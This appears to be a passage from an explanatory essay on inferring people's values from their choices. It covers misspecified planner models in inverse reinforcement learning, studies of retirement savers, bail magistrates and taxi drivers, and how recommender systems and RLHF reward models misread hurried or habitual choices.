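A wrong belief about where actions lead can do even more damage. In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land them straight right, up and right, or down and right. One value function gives 1 point for each of these landings. Another takes away 1 point for landing straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both give leftward moves the same values with the signs reversed. The two functions therefore lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid, but to opposite behaviour on a dry grid, where every step goes straight. An observer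 who sees someone walk right on a dry grid, but believes the grid is slippery, could infer the second function. A system acting on that function would walk left on the dry grid.

These are worst-case results, and one strange value function is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer who can rule out such functions in advance may avoid some of these problems. Few people would consider the explanation that a commuter loses 900 units of value by turning left and regains nearly all of it at the bakery. But ruling it out requires a normative assumption about what people plausibly want, and the observer has to make sure that this assumption doesn't also exclude the true values.

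### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they start with a worst case of their own. Someone picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of

a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

The observer sees the person choose one number and wants to infer θ from it. High numbers give the most reward if θ is near 1, and low numbers do if θ is near 0. The observer assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is true with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, the person wildly overrates the numbers in a tiny interval next to 1. We can make the observer's model as accurate as we like by narrowing this interval. But if the person's choice falls inside it, the observer infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

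Hong and colleagues prove that someone could have a quirk like this for any set of observed choices, as long as the options vary continuously. They don't expect anyone to meet such a person, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the choices that the observer happens to see. Their main result covers better-behaved planners:

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

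The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if we plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against the person's values, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.4, and halving the model error halves that limit.

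The condition rules out a choice that becomes less likely as some value rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues found such a choice on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move if a reward is worth 0 to 4 or 6 to 10, but not in between. Taken literally, the condition also fails for a tenant who carefully adds up three values. This tenant's choice between a flat that is only near and one that is only quiet doesn't depend on what brightness is worth, so the curve is flat in that direction. Hong and colleagues suspect that a weaker condition might be enough.

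They also prove a limit on the model error that a wrong discount rate can cause:

model error ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × gap between the rates / ((1 − assumed rate) × (1 − true rate))

This limit is too loose to be much of an answer to the bakery example. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500. In Hong and colleagues' test grids, the unknown value was between 1 and 4, so the squared error couldn't exceed 9 even if the observer guessed blindly.

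The tests are more reassuring. In the grids, simulated people could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer spot worth 1, and 30% of their moves went astray. Some of them underestimated that risk, and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed neither bias and tried to infer what the goal was worth. The error in its estimate grew with the error in its model of the person, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in the computer game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of a landing pad from the actions of pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

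Ten real people also played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human planner. They then moved the observer's model in steps from near-perfect piloting towards the imitation, and with each step the observer inferred the pad's position more accurately. This is good evidence that an ordinary human failing needn't ruin the inference. But the observer had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew that each step brought the model closer to the truth, whereas someone adjusting a model of how a tenant chooses flats can't be sure of that.

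### Why the two sides disagree

The disagreement is mostly about which values the observer has to consider. Skalse and Abate allow almost any value function, including ones with huge penalties and bonuses that cancel each other out. Hong and colleagues rule these out by assuming that the data would determine the values uniquely if the observer had the right planner. As the last section showed, data from a single environment usually don't determine the values uniquely.

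Hong and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between the true and inferred numbers. Skalse and Abate object that values of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite actions, while values of 3 and 300 are far apart but lead to the same one. The objection is fair, but Skalse and Abate's own measure counts a reversed preference as a complete failure even if almost nothing is at stake.

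Neither side guarantees low regret in an arbitrary new environment. Hong and colleagues say they can't bound it without knowing something about that environment, because some environments magnify small differences between the true and inferred values. Their reassuring result therefore doesn't cover the move to another city.

### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop with two packets of peanuts. One is flashy and expensive, while the other is dull and cheap and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. An observer who assumes that the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

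Suppose the observer wrongly assumes that the shopper compared both packets, and is deciding whether the flashy one is worth 1 unit more to the shopper than the dull one, or 1 unit less. With β at 1, someone who compared both would buy the flashy packet 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, so each purchase of it multiplies the odds of the first case by 2.7. Ten purchases multiply the odds by about 22,000. An observer who knew that the shopper never noticed the dull packet would leave the odds unchanged.

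Freedman and colleagues used simulated grids with lava and a goal to test what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person considered. They measured the extra regret compared with an observer who knew the person's real options. The median was zero for every type of error, which suggests that the errors often left the observer's behaviour unchanged. The average was also close to zero when the best option was on both the person's list and the observer's. When the person had missed the best option, the average was 0.23 if the observer's list contained everything the person considered plus other options. The average rose to 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, if the observer's list contained other options but left out some that the person considered.

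In the worst cases, the observer inferred the opposite of the truth. The simulated person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The observer's list contained that route and several shorter ones with even less lava, but not the route the person had rejected, so it seemed to the observer that the person had taken a longer route to find lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. Assuming too many makes the complete reversal less likely, but it fails with the peanuts, and it suits someone who satisfices particularly badly. If a tenant takes the first flat under a certain rent, an observer who counts every advertisement as an option will wrongly conclude that the tenant rejected the brighter flats further down the page.

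### Biases that give people away

A person's bias can help an observer infer what the person wants, if the observer knows which bias it is. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated drivers with four possible sets of tastes, some of which put more weight on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, whatever their tastes. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed overtook by going off the road. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned was about as uncertain after watching a seven-step driver as if all four sets of tastes were still possible, but after watching a three-step driver, only about as uncertain as if two were.

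The same thing happened in small random environments. Chan and colleagues tried eight departures from perfect rationality, including random slips, optimism and several kinds of short-sightedness. Seven of them, at some strength, made a correctly modelled person reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational one. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model of the planner. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the observer's inferences were sometimes worse than its initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the observer concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the better one. Assuming the right kind of bias often helped a great deal, even at the wrong strength, and assuming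 the wrong kind of short-sightedness was still better than assuming none.

All these people were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's true values well enough to grade the observer's answers. The encouraging half of the result also doesn't extend to the tenant. A bias reveals more if it makes people with different values behave differently, but a lexicographic rule makes them behave more alike. Tenants who value nearness at 3, 4 or 100, and check the attributes in the same order, all make the same choices. An observer who models the rule perfectly learns only that order, not how much each attribute matters.

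### Better predictions, worse values

Judging a model of the chooser by how well it predicts choices can favour the wrong explanation, and nobody can check the inferred values directly to catch the mistake. Suppose a pianist practises scales on 99 evenings and plays a concert on the hundredth. An observer who thinks the pianist simply loves scales is right about 99 evenings. Another observer correctly thinks the pianist is preparing for the concert, but expects too many rest days and gets five evenings wrong. The first observer predicts better, but a system that acts on that observer's explanation would never suggest a quicker way to prepare.

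This happens because only a tiny share of a person's choices may reveal their values, while small errors about habits can affect the rest. Testing predictions in more environments doesn't always help. If someone bites their nails wherever they live, their behavior will keep fitting the theory that they enjoy it.

The tenant is another example. As long as the observer assumes addition, getting the tenant's values right means accepting a worse fit.

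More flexible statistical methods solve only part of this problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that too rigid a formula for the values can bias the estimates and make conclusions about changed conditions unreliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this error from assuming the wrong planner. With the wrong planner, a method can still produce a well-defined value function that may not be the person's own.

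A more flexible model of the tenant's values can reduce the loss for a while. Suppose the observer gives each of the eight flats its own value instead of assuming that a flat's value is the sum of its attributes' values. In the old market, the tenant chooses either the near-only flat or the quiet-and-bright flat over the same three flats, and chooses the same three others over either of them, so the observer values the two equally. A system in the new city would then choose between them at random and lose 0.5 units on average instead of 1. But once the observer sees the tenant take near-only flats there, the system loses the full 1 unit again.

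### What a shortcut breaks

The tenant's rule breaks the condition behind Hong and colleagues' bound. As the tenant comes to value quiet more, their choices stay the same until quiet matters more than nearness. The tenant then checks quiet first, and several choices change at once. The curve of probabilities is therefore flat on both sides of a jump, so c is zero and the bound places no limit on the error.

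Villin and colleagues don't need that condition, but their bound grows with the person's own regret, as the last section explained. The bound isn't much use to someone who wants a system to choose better than they do.

A small average error can also hide a large error on one pair. With the true values and β at 1, the Boltzmann-rational model's divergence from the tenant's behaviour averages about 0.15 over the old market's 27 pairs. For the missing pair it is 1.31, nearly nine times as large. The observer can't discover this before the move, because they would need to know the tenant's true values and the tenant's answer to a choice that the old city never offered.

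## What do records of saving, bail and taxi driving show?

Researchers can't observe a person's values directly, but they have large records of choices that affected people's savings, freedom or wages. In three sets of these records, researchers found a simple rule for dividing retirement savings, one for granting bail and one for deciding when to end a taxi shift. Other researchers disputed all three findings. Each dispute is about which planner produced the choices, so it also affects what an observer would infer about what the people wanted.

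### Splitting savings evenly

Many American employees save for retirement in a 401(k) plan, dividing their contributions among funds their employer offers. Some of these funds hold stocks, and others hold safer investments such as bonds. Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some people follow a "1/n strategy", dividing their money evenly among all n funds. They also found that the share of money in stocks depended strongly on the share of funds that held stocks. Their experiments typically offered two to five funds, and their database covered 1.56 million 401(k) investors, according to Morrin, Inman and colleagues (2012), in *Investing for Retirement*.

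Suppose an observer doesn't know about this rule and assumes that each saver has picked the best mix for their own attitude to risk. If we treat bonds as safe, a standard formula in finance gives that mix:

stock share = premium / (risk aversion × variance)

The premium is how much more stocks earn than bonds in an average year, say 6%. The variance of stock returns is the square of their standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 20% gives a variance of 0.04. Risk aversion measures how much return a person would give up for safety. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 who held only stocks would give up about 6 percentage points a year to avoid the ups and downs.

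Since 0.06 / 0.04 is 1.5, the observer finds a saver's risk aversion by dividing 1.5 by their stock share:

| Funds on the list | Share in stocks under an even split | Inferred risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| One stock, one bond | 50% | 3 |
| Four stock, one bond | 80% | 1.875 |
| One stock, four bond | 20% | 7.5 |

All three rows could describe one person who changed jobs twice. The observer would think that this person had become four times as averse to risk between the second job and the third.

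Suppose a saver's true risk aversion is 3. In the first job, the even split happens to be exactly what the saver wants, so the observer infers the right value. A system that uses this value in the third job will put half the money in stocks. The saver's own rule would put in only a fifth, so inferring the value clearly beats copying the rule here. But an observer who first meets the saver in the third job will infer 7.5 and keep 20% in stocks wherever the saver goes next. Given the saver's true risk aversion, that is as bad as losing about half a percentage point of return a year, or $540 on savings of $100,000. The record doesn't show which situation the observer is in, because people can split their money evenly whatever their attitude to risk.

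### What individual savers did

Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, give good reason to think that few people follow the rule this literally. They studied the 2001 records of 572,157 people in about 640 plans, which offered between 4 and 59 funds. The median saver used three funds, and this number hardly changed with the number offered. Fewer than 0.5% of people had money in every fund on offer, and even in plans with ten funds or fewer, only about 1% did.

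People often split their money evenly among the funds they had picked for themselves. Huberman and Jiang looked at 20,268 people who had joined that year and were using between two and five funds. About a third had divided their money roughly evenly, including 64% of those with two funds and 18% of those with three. Another 10% of the three-fund group put half in one fund and a quarter in each of the others.

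Dividing savings evenly among the chosen funds can be rational, as Huberman and Jiang point out. Someone who wants three quarters of their savings in stocks can pick three stock funds and one bond fund, then split the money evenly. The observer's formula then gives only roughly the right risk aversion. With three funds, an even split can put nothing, a third, two thirds or everything in stocks, so a saver with a true risk aversion of 3 will seem to have either 4.5 or 2.25.

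The formula fails completely for the 13% of savers who put no contributions into stocks, because it gives everyone some stocks unless their risk aversion is infinite. It seems much more likely that these savers owned stocks in another account, or had ruled them out without weighing the pros and cons. An observer can't tell which from the records of a single account.

Huberman and Jiang also challenge the claim that the list itself affects how people invest. In plans with more than ten funds, they found no correlation between the share of funds on the list that were stock funds and the share of contributions that went into stocks. They did find a correlation in smaller plans, but note that it could arise because people had too few funds to get the mix they wanted.

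They acknowledge that the lists in their test were too similar to reveal anything but a strong effect. For more than 90% of savers, stock funds made up between 56% and 77% of the list. Someone who copied those proportions exactly would seem to have a risk aversion between 1.9 and 2.7. Lists like those in the second and third rows of the table, where the observer makes the largest errors, were rare.

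Morrin and colleagues suggest how both sides could be right. The plans in Thaler and Benartzi's study offered 6.8 funds on average, and those in Huberman and Jiang's offered 13.7. In one of Morrin and colleagues' experiments, 260 people imagined joining a plan with either three funds or fifteen, a third of them stock funds in each case. Across three such experiments and a set of real plan records, people who were offered more funds were less likely to use all of them, but more likely to split their money evenly over the funds they chose, provided that the number they chose was easy to divide by. The number of funds offered therefore seems to change the rule people use. An observer who worked out exactly how people choose from five funds would have the wrong planner for the same people choosing from twenty.

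### Passing the buck on bail

When an English court adjourns a case, magistrates decide whether to release the defendant without conditions, release them with conditions or keep them in custody. Dhami studied these decisions in a doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001). A later article by Dhami, *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), tested two models on the decisions of two London courts.

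One model weighed and combined the relevant facts, as due process requires. The other was a series of yes/no checks, taken in order: whether the prosecution wanted the defendant restricted, whether an earlier bench had imposed restrictions, and whether the police had. It predicts conditions or custody at the first yes, and release without conditions if every answer is no. The checks predicted the magistrates' decisions better in both courts. Dhami calls this "passing the buck", and found that the earlier decisions the magistrates relied on weren't significantly related to the characteristics of the cases.

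If an observer assumes that the magistrates weighed everything that mattered to them, the values the observer infers will depend heavily on what the model includes. A model with only the facts of each case will make the magistrates seem almost indifferent to those facts. Adding the earlier decisions will make them seem to value agreeing with police and prosecutors above nearly everything else.

Few magistrates would say that either description fits them. They might care a great deal about public safety and trust the police to have looked into it. They might fear blame if they release someone the prosecution wanted held, or they might just have many cases to get through. Any of these can lead to the same decisions in the same court.

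The difference would matter if a system trained on these decisions advised a court where the police and prosecutors give no opinion. The answer to every check would be no, so a system that had learned to value agreement would release everyone without conditions. That might suit a magistrate who wanted to decide quickly, but one who trusted the police would want someone else to assess the danger before anyone was released.

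Other researchers doubt that a checklist describes judges' decisions better than weighing does. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) reports Arndt Bröder's objection that an earlier comparison by Dhami and Peter Ayton was unfair because the checklist had one more adjustable setting than the weighing model. Leiser and Schatzberg then compared the two types of model on 639 cases decided by two traffic judges in Israel. They used the best number of variables for each type and tested the models on cases that hadn't been used to fit them. The weighing model did slightly better.

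This is only indirect evidence about bail, because the traffic judges were passing sentence. The study also couldn't have detected buck-passing, since none of its eleven variables was an earlier decision by the police, a prosecutor or another court. But it shows how hard it is to recover a planner from court files. The checklist used only a fraction of the variables and fitted nearly as well as weighing did, much as it would in Şimşek's data sets.

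Leiser and Schatzberg also had to guess at part of what the judges valued before they could test how the judges decided. A sentence could combine a fine, a suspended licence and jail, and the judges treated these as partly interchangeable. They might tell a driver who needed to work that they would impose another punishment instead of a suspension. Leiser and Schatzberg tried several times to find out how the judges weighed the three punishments, then gave up and counted them equally. They wanted to ask the judges how they made decisions, but both judges refused to discuss it.

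### When does a taxi driver go home?

New York taxi drivers are useful to economists because they have some freedom to choose their hours. Drivers commonly lease a cab for a twelve-hour shift and can stop early. One good day makes almost no difference to a driver's lifetime wealth, so standard economic theory predicts that drivers will work longer on days when pay is better.

*Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) found the opposite in two of three samples. Inexperienced drivers worked about 1% fewer hours when the hourly wage was 1% higher, so their daily income stayed roughly the same. Camerer and colleagues concluded that these drivers decide their hours one day at a time, setting a loose income target and going home when they reach it.

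Such a target can reduce a driver's earnings. A driver who aims for $250 a day works five hours on a day that pays $50 an hour and ten hours on a day that pays $25, making $500 in 15 hours. Working ten hours on the better-paid day and five on the other would make $625 in the same time. An observer who assumes that the driver is choosing well will conclude that money beyond $250 a day is worth very little to the driver. A system that acts on this conclusion will turn down well-paid extra hours, even if the driver would have wanted them.

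The economist Henry Farber doubted the finding itself. The hourly wage in these records is income divided by hours, so an error in the hours can create a false link between longer days and lower wages. A driver who makes $240 in eight hours earns $30 an hour. If the record wrongly shows ten hours, the day looks longer and worse paid, at $24 an hour. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the wages of other drivers on the same day. Farber replied that some conditions on a given day affect both what drivers earn and how willing they are to work.

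Farber (2005), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, looked instead at whether drivers stopped or carried on after each trip. Hours worked so far mattered much more than income so far, which may have had no effect. But Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, analysed the same data and concluded that drivers do have targets for both hours and income, based on what they expect from the day.

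More data didn't settle the argument over income targets. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) used records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally work more when pay is higher. New drivers who responded less to pay were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned quickly. In the published version, Farber concluded that income targets aren't an important factor in how long drivers work. Yet the same analysis found that about a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers worked less when pay was higher.

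### A target that moves

*Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) offers a way to reconcile these results. It uses about 170 million trips from 2013 to compare drivers who had worked the same number of hours, allowing for the time, place, weather and each driver's habits. After eight and a half hours, a driver has a 13.2% chance of stopping at the end of a trip. In relative terms, earning 10% more than usual, or about $26, raises that chance by 3%, to roughly 13.6%, while working another ten minutes raises it by more than 7%.

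An extra $26 earned in the eighth hour raises a driver's chance of stopping by about 10% in relative terms, while the same amount earned in the first four hours has little or no effect. This is strong evidence against a fixed daily target, because a driver aiming for $250 would care only about the total, not when the money came.

In Thakral and Tô's explanation, drivers compare their income with what they expect to earn, and they mind falling short more than they enjoy going over. This expected income serves as a target, which adjusts gradually to what they actually earn. If a driver unexpectedly makes an extra $50, the target rises by about $20 within an hour and $45 within four hours. Until the target adjusts, the driver is well ahead of it, so earning more seems less important and the driver is more inclined to go home. In the model that best fits the records, a dollar below the target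 counts 2.6 times as much as a dollar above it.

A system advising a driver who has just had a surprisingly good hour should let them go home if their dislike of falling short is part of what they value. If that dislike is a habit that costs them money, the system should suggest that they keep driving, especially as Thakral and Tô found that a good hour tends to be followed by better earnings. The records show only when drivers stopped, so they fit both readings equally well.

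They also can't show how strongly drivers feel about gains and losses. In Thakral and Tô's model, the 2.6 combines two numbers:

2.6 = 1 + (λ − 1) × η

Here λ is how much worse a loss feels than an equal gain, and η is how much these feelings count compared with the money and effort themselves. The values λ = 3 and η = 0.8 give 2.6, and so do λ = 5 and η = 0.4. Drivers with either pair of values put the same relative weight on losses when deciding whether to stop. But if a system could lower their expectations by $10 on a day when they were already ahead, this would be worth $8 to the first driver and $4 to the second, according to the model. The records can't show which pair is right, for much the same reason that Kőszegi and Rabin's choosers couldn't reveal which situations made them happier.

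### Perhaps there is no target

Income can seem to make people stop work even when nobody has an income target. Bessone and Pugliese (2021), in *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, attribute this appearance to good pay changing who is still working.

Suppose 200 taxi drivers are each working a shift, and 100 of them are tired. If the first hour pays badly, the tired drivers go home at the end of it, and the other 100 work the second hour and carry on after it. If the first hour pays well, the money keeps even the tired drivers going, so all 200 work the second hour, but the tired ones go home at the end of it. An observer who can't see tiredness finds that, of the drivers who worked the second hour, none stopped after the bad pay and half stopped after the good pay, so earning more seems to have made them quit.

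Bessone and Pugliese tested this on 452 people who did data-entry work in Chennai, India. The workers could choose when to leave, and their pay for each piece of work varied randomly during the day. A standard analysis seemed to show strong income targeting, mostly in response to recent earnings, just as Thakral and Tô had found. But when Bessone and Pugliese compared only workers who had just stayed through a spell of the lowest pay, the apparent effect of income disappeared. In their model, anyone willing to stay through such a spell is keen to work regardless of earlier earnings, so the comparison is fair.

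This is a serious challenge to the taxi findings, but it doesn't overturn them. The corrected method can't measure the effect of pay earned just before the decision, which is where Thakral and Tô found the largest effect. Typing in an office may also differ from driving a cab. Still, the taxi records don't show how tired a driver was on a particular day, so they can't rule out this explanation.

Some workers do seem to have daily income targets, perhaps for good reasons. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya who reported how much cash they needed each day. Many treated that amount as the day's target. Dupas and Robinson suggest that drivers may use the target to keep themselves from quitting early, since the job is so tiring. A system that persuaded them to drop the target to raise their earnings on good days might leave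 them working too little on bad ones.

### What randomisation adds

Ordinary records can show that a specific rule doesn't explain people's choices. Huberman and Jiang's savers can't all be splitting their money across every fund on the list, and Thakral and Tô's drivers can't just be working towards a fixed sum. Both results needed records of individual decisions. Averages for whole plans can mislead, because an employer whose staff like stocks may offer more stock funds, and the staff will then seem to be choosing stocks because the list has more stock funds.

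Randomly assigning people different lists would rule out that explanation, but not every other one. Bessone and Pugliese show that fatigue can create a false income effect even when pay is random, because workers still choose when to leave. Some of their evidence therefore comes from days when workers earned a large bonus for stopping exactly at 5 pm. Hardly anyone left early on those days, so the people still working were the same whatever they had earned, and they showed no sign of easing off after good pay. Thakral and Tô raise a different problem with an experiment that gave market vendors unexpected cash in the morning. If the cash doesn't change how much a vendor works that day, the vendor may have no target, or the target may have adjusted to the cash by the afternoon.

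Even an experiment that identified a saver's rule beyond doubt would not establish the saver's values. Suppose researchers gave the same saver two lists at random, and the saver put 80% in stocks with one and 20% with the other. The saver can't have wanted both mixes at once, so an observer would know that the list affected the choice. But the formula would still give a risk aversion of 1.875 from one list and 7.5 from the other. Averaging the two stock shares gives 50%, which is the right mix only if the saver's true risk aversion is 3.

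## What do deployed AI systems take people's choices to mean?

The researchers who argued over savers, magistrates and taxi drivers were trying to explain past choices. Companies that rank posts, recommend films or train chatbots use similar records to decide what people see next, usually without asking which planner produced those choices. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that these companies predict behaviour but hope to learn something else, such as what people prefer or what an expert really thinks. They call this an inversion problem because it requires working backwards from behaviour to a mental state that the data don't measure.

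Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and keeps the shelves stocked. The owner can't resist Doritos, so has only ever bought a few small bags. The owner finishes every bag, so the pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more and more of those. Its predictions are always right. Eating whatever was on the shelf did little harm while the owner decided what to stock, but now the pantry decides.

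More data would only improve the predictions. Kleinberg et al. compare the task to reading a submarine's sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time to a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels in water of a certain temperature, pressure and salinity. To infer values from choices, a system would likewise need to know the planner, the process by which people turn their values into choices.

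The same problem affects programs that learn to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg et al. know of no medical program that accounts for fatigue, and the training data typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. The program therefore learns from mistakes caused by fatigue as if they were correct diagnoses.

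A rough model of how people turn their values into choices can still help a great deal. People searching the web tend to click on results near the top and stop once they find something good enough, even if a better result is further down. Researchers measured this habit by tracking people's eye movements, and designers improved search engines by allowing for it, without needing a full theory of what searchers want.

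### Haste in the training data

Two of the same researchers, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, helped to test the idea on a shortcut that few people would defend. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, start from evidence that people favour their own group more when they choose quickly. In their model, the chance that someone clicks on a post from another group is

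P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u × (1 − b)))

where u is the post's value to the person and b is the bias, which is larger when the person is in a hurry. For a post from the person's own group, b is zero. Suppose a post is worth 1. The person clicks on it 73% of the time if it comes from their own group. If it comes from another group, they click 71% of the time with a bias of 0.1, and 65% of the time with a bias of 0.4. A system that ranks posts by clicks will treat the whole difference as a difference in value, and the difference will be larger if the clicks were hasty.

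(The formula works as intended only when u is positive. If a post is worth −1, the same bias makes people more likely to click on it. The researchers' prediction needs only the simpler assumption that haste lowers the click rate for other groups.)

To test this, Agan and colleagues asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender. The researchers chose names that suggest a particular race and gender and assigned them at random, so the names carried no information about the films. They also rushed some participants, selected at random, by giving them five minutes to choose and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

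Rushed participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender shared their race or gender. Among participants who weren't rushed, the gap was about 1 point and not clearly different from zero. For comparison, people chose films recommended by someone from another group about 18% of the time.

The researchers then trained one recommender program on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same people, whose choices neither had seen. The program trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unrushed choices ranked them about 1 place higher. This is good evidence that a system can pick up a bias from the conditions in which people chose, because the people and films were otherwise alike.

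A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a weaker result. The men showed no significant own-group bias in either condition, and haste made no detectable difference, but the program trained on their rushed choices still favoured own-group recommendations by 3.3 places, against 1.9 for the other program. As Agan and colleagues explain, a program averages over many similar choices, which removes random variation and makes a small bias easier to see. Averaging can also make a chance difference in the training data look reliable, so the first experiment is much better evidence about haste.

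In a third experiment, the researchers showed white men the films either in random order or in the order a biased program had chosen. The men favoured own-group recommendations by less than 1 percentage point when the order was random and by about 4 points when the program chose it, presumably because people look at the top of a list first. A company that retrained its program on these choices would find stronger evidence for a preference that the program had partly created.

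### Two rankings on Facebook

Agan and colleagues also looked for the effect on Facebook, where News Feed ranks posts and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The researchers therefore expected more bias in News Feed.

For the audit, American users shared their screens while an assistant recorded the first 60 posts in their feed and each poster's apparent race. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 to 7. For friend suggestions, they rated how familiar the person was. The researchers compared where people from the user's own group and people from other groups appeared, holding these ratings constant. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, using religion (Hindu or Muslim) instead of race.

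| Own-group advantage in ranking | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 places (standard error 0.21) | −0.24 places (standard error 0.22) |
| India, by religion | 1.11 places (standard error 0.40) | About a fifth of a place, not distinguishable from zero |

The American sample had 662 users for News Feed and about 436 for friend suggestions, which was large enough to rule out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places in the suggestions. The Indian sample was too small to rule out an advantage as large as about 0.84 places.

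A post that a user wanted to see one standard deviation more than average ranked only 1.7 places higher, so the effect of sharing the user's race, about one place in 60, was equivalent to about 0.7 of a standard deviation of stated interest. The feed's ranking therefore depended on something other than what people said they wanted.

Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two rankings differ in other ways and that they can't see Facebook's methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of haste. The ratings also differ, since knowing someone isn't the same as wanting them as a friend. The audits show fairly convincingly that News Feed is biased, but the claim that hurried clicks caused the bias rests mostly on the film experiment.

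Users might also have hidden a real preference for their own group when they rated the posts. Posts from their own group made up 44.7% of those they rated highest, compared with 59.9% of those they had recently reacted to or commented on. But Agan and colleagues report that nobody had told the users what the study was about, and that none of the 50 they asked guessed it had to do with race, which makes deliberate hiding unlikely. Treating the slower judgement as the person's value and the faster one as the mistake still requires a normative assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can know someone's true preferences for certain.

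### What raters reward

Chatbot developers can pay people to compare answers instead of relying on hurried clicks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer. They fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters pick one answer over the other. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

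The usual reward model is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options, so it treats any consistent habit of the raters as something they value. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the model scores the longer answer 0.2 higher, since exp(0.2) is about 55/45. The difference in scores would be the same if the raters found longer answers 0.2 units more useful.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired, or who can't easily judge an answer's content, may fall back on the rule that longer is better. This rule is often sensible, because a thorough answer usually takes more words.

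Raters' preference for longer answers looks weak in ordinary data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers raters chose averaged about 956 characters, and the ones they rejected about 940. *Cheems* (2025), which builds reward models for Chinese, found that raters tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. So raters seem to stop relying on length when it is no longer a good guide, but a reward model that has seen few very long answers may keep scoring longer ones higher.

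Reward models seem to exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, more of the feature went with slightly lower human ratings (a correlation of −0.12) but higher scores from a strong reward model (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

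The researchers traced part of this to the training data. In 2,500 of the comparisons used to train these reward models, when only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. This doesn't prove that raters care about lists or jargon, because better answers may simply contain more of them. But a reward model can learn to favor the lists and jargon themselves, and then overrate an answer that was rewritten to include them without being improved.

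Some ratings may not express a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from the data and found that the majority judgment of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random error, removing those raters shouldn't move the average so far in one direction. But removing raters also changes whose values are counted, so some of the shift may reflect real disagreement among raters.

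Raters' working conditions could matter, as conditions did in the film experiment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check whether raters' state affects which answers they reward. Developers would need to record working conditions, just as hospitals would need to record how long a radiologist had been on shift.

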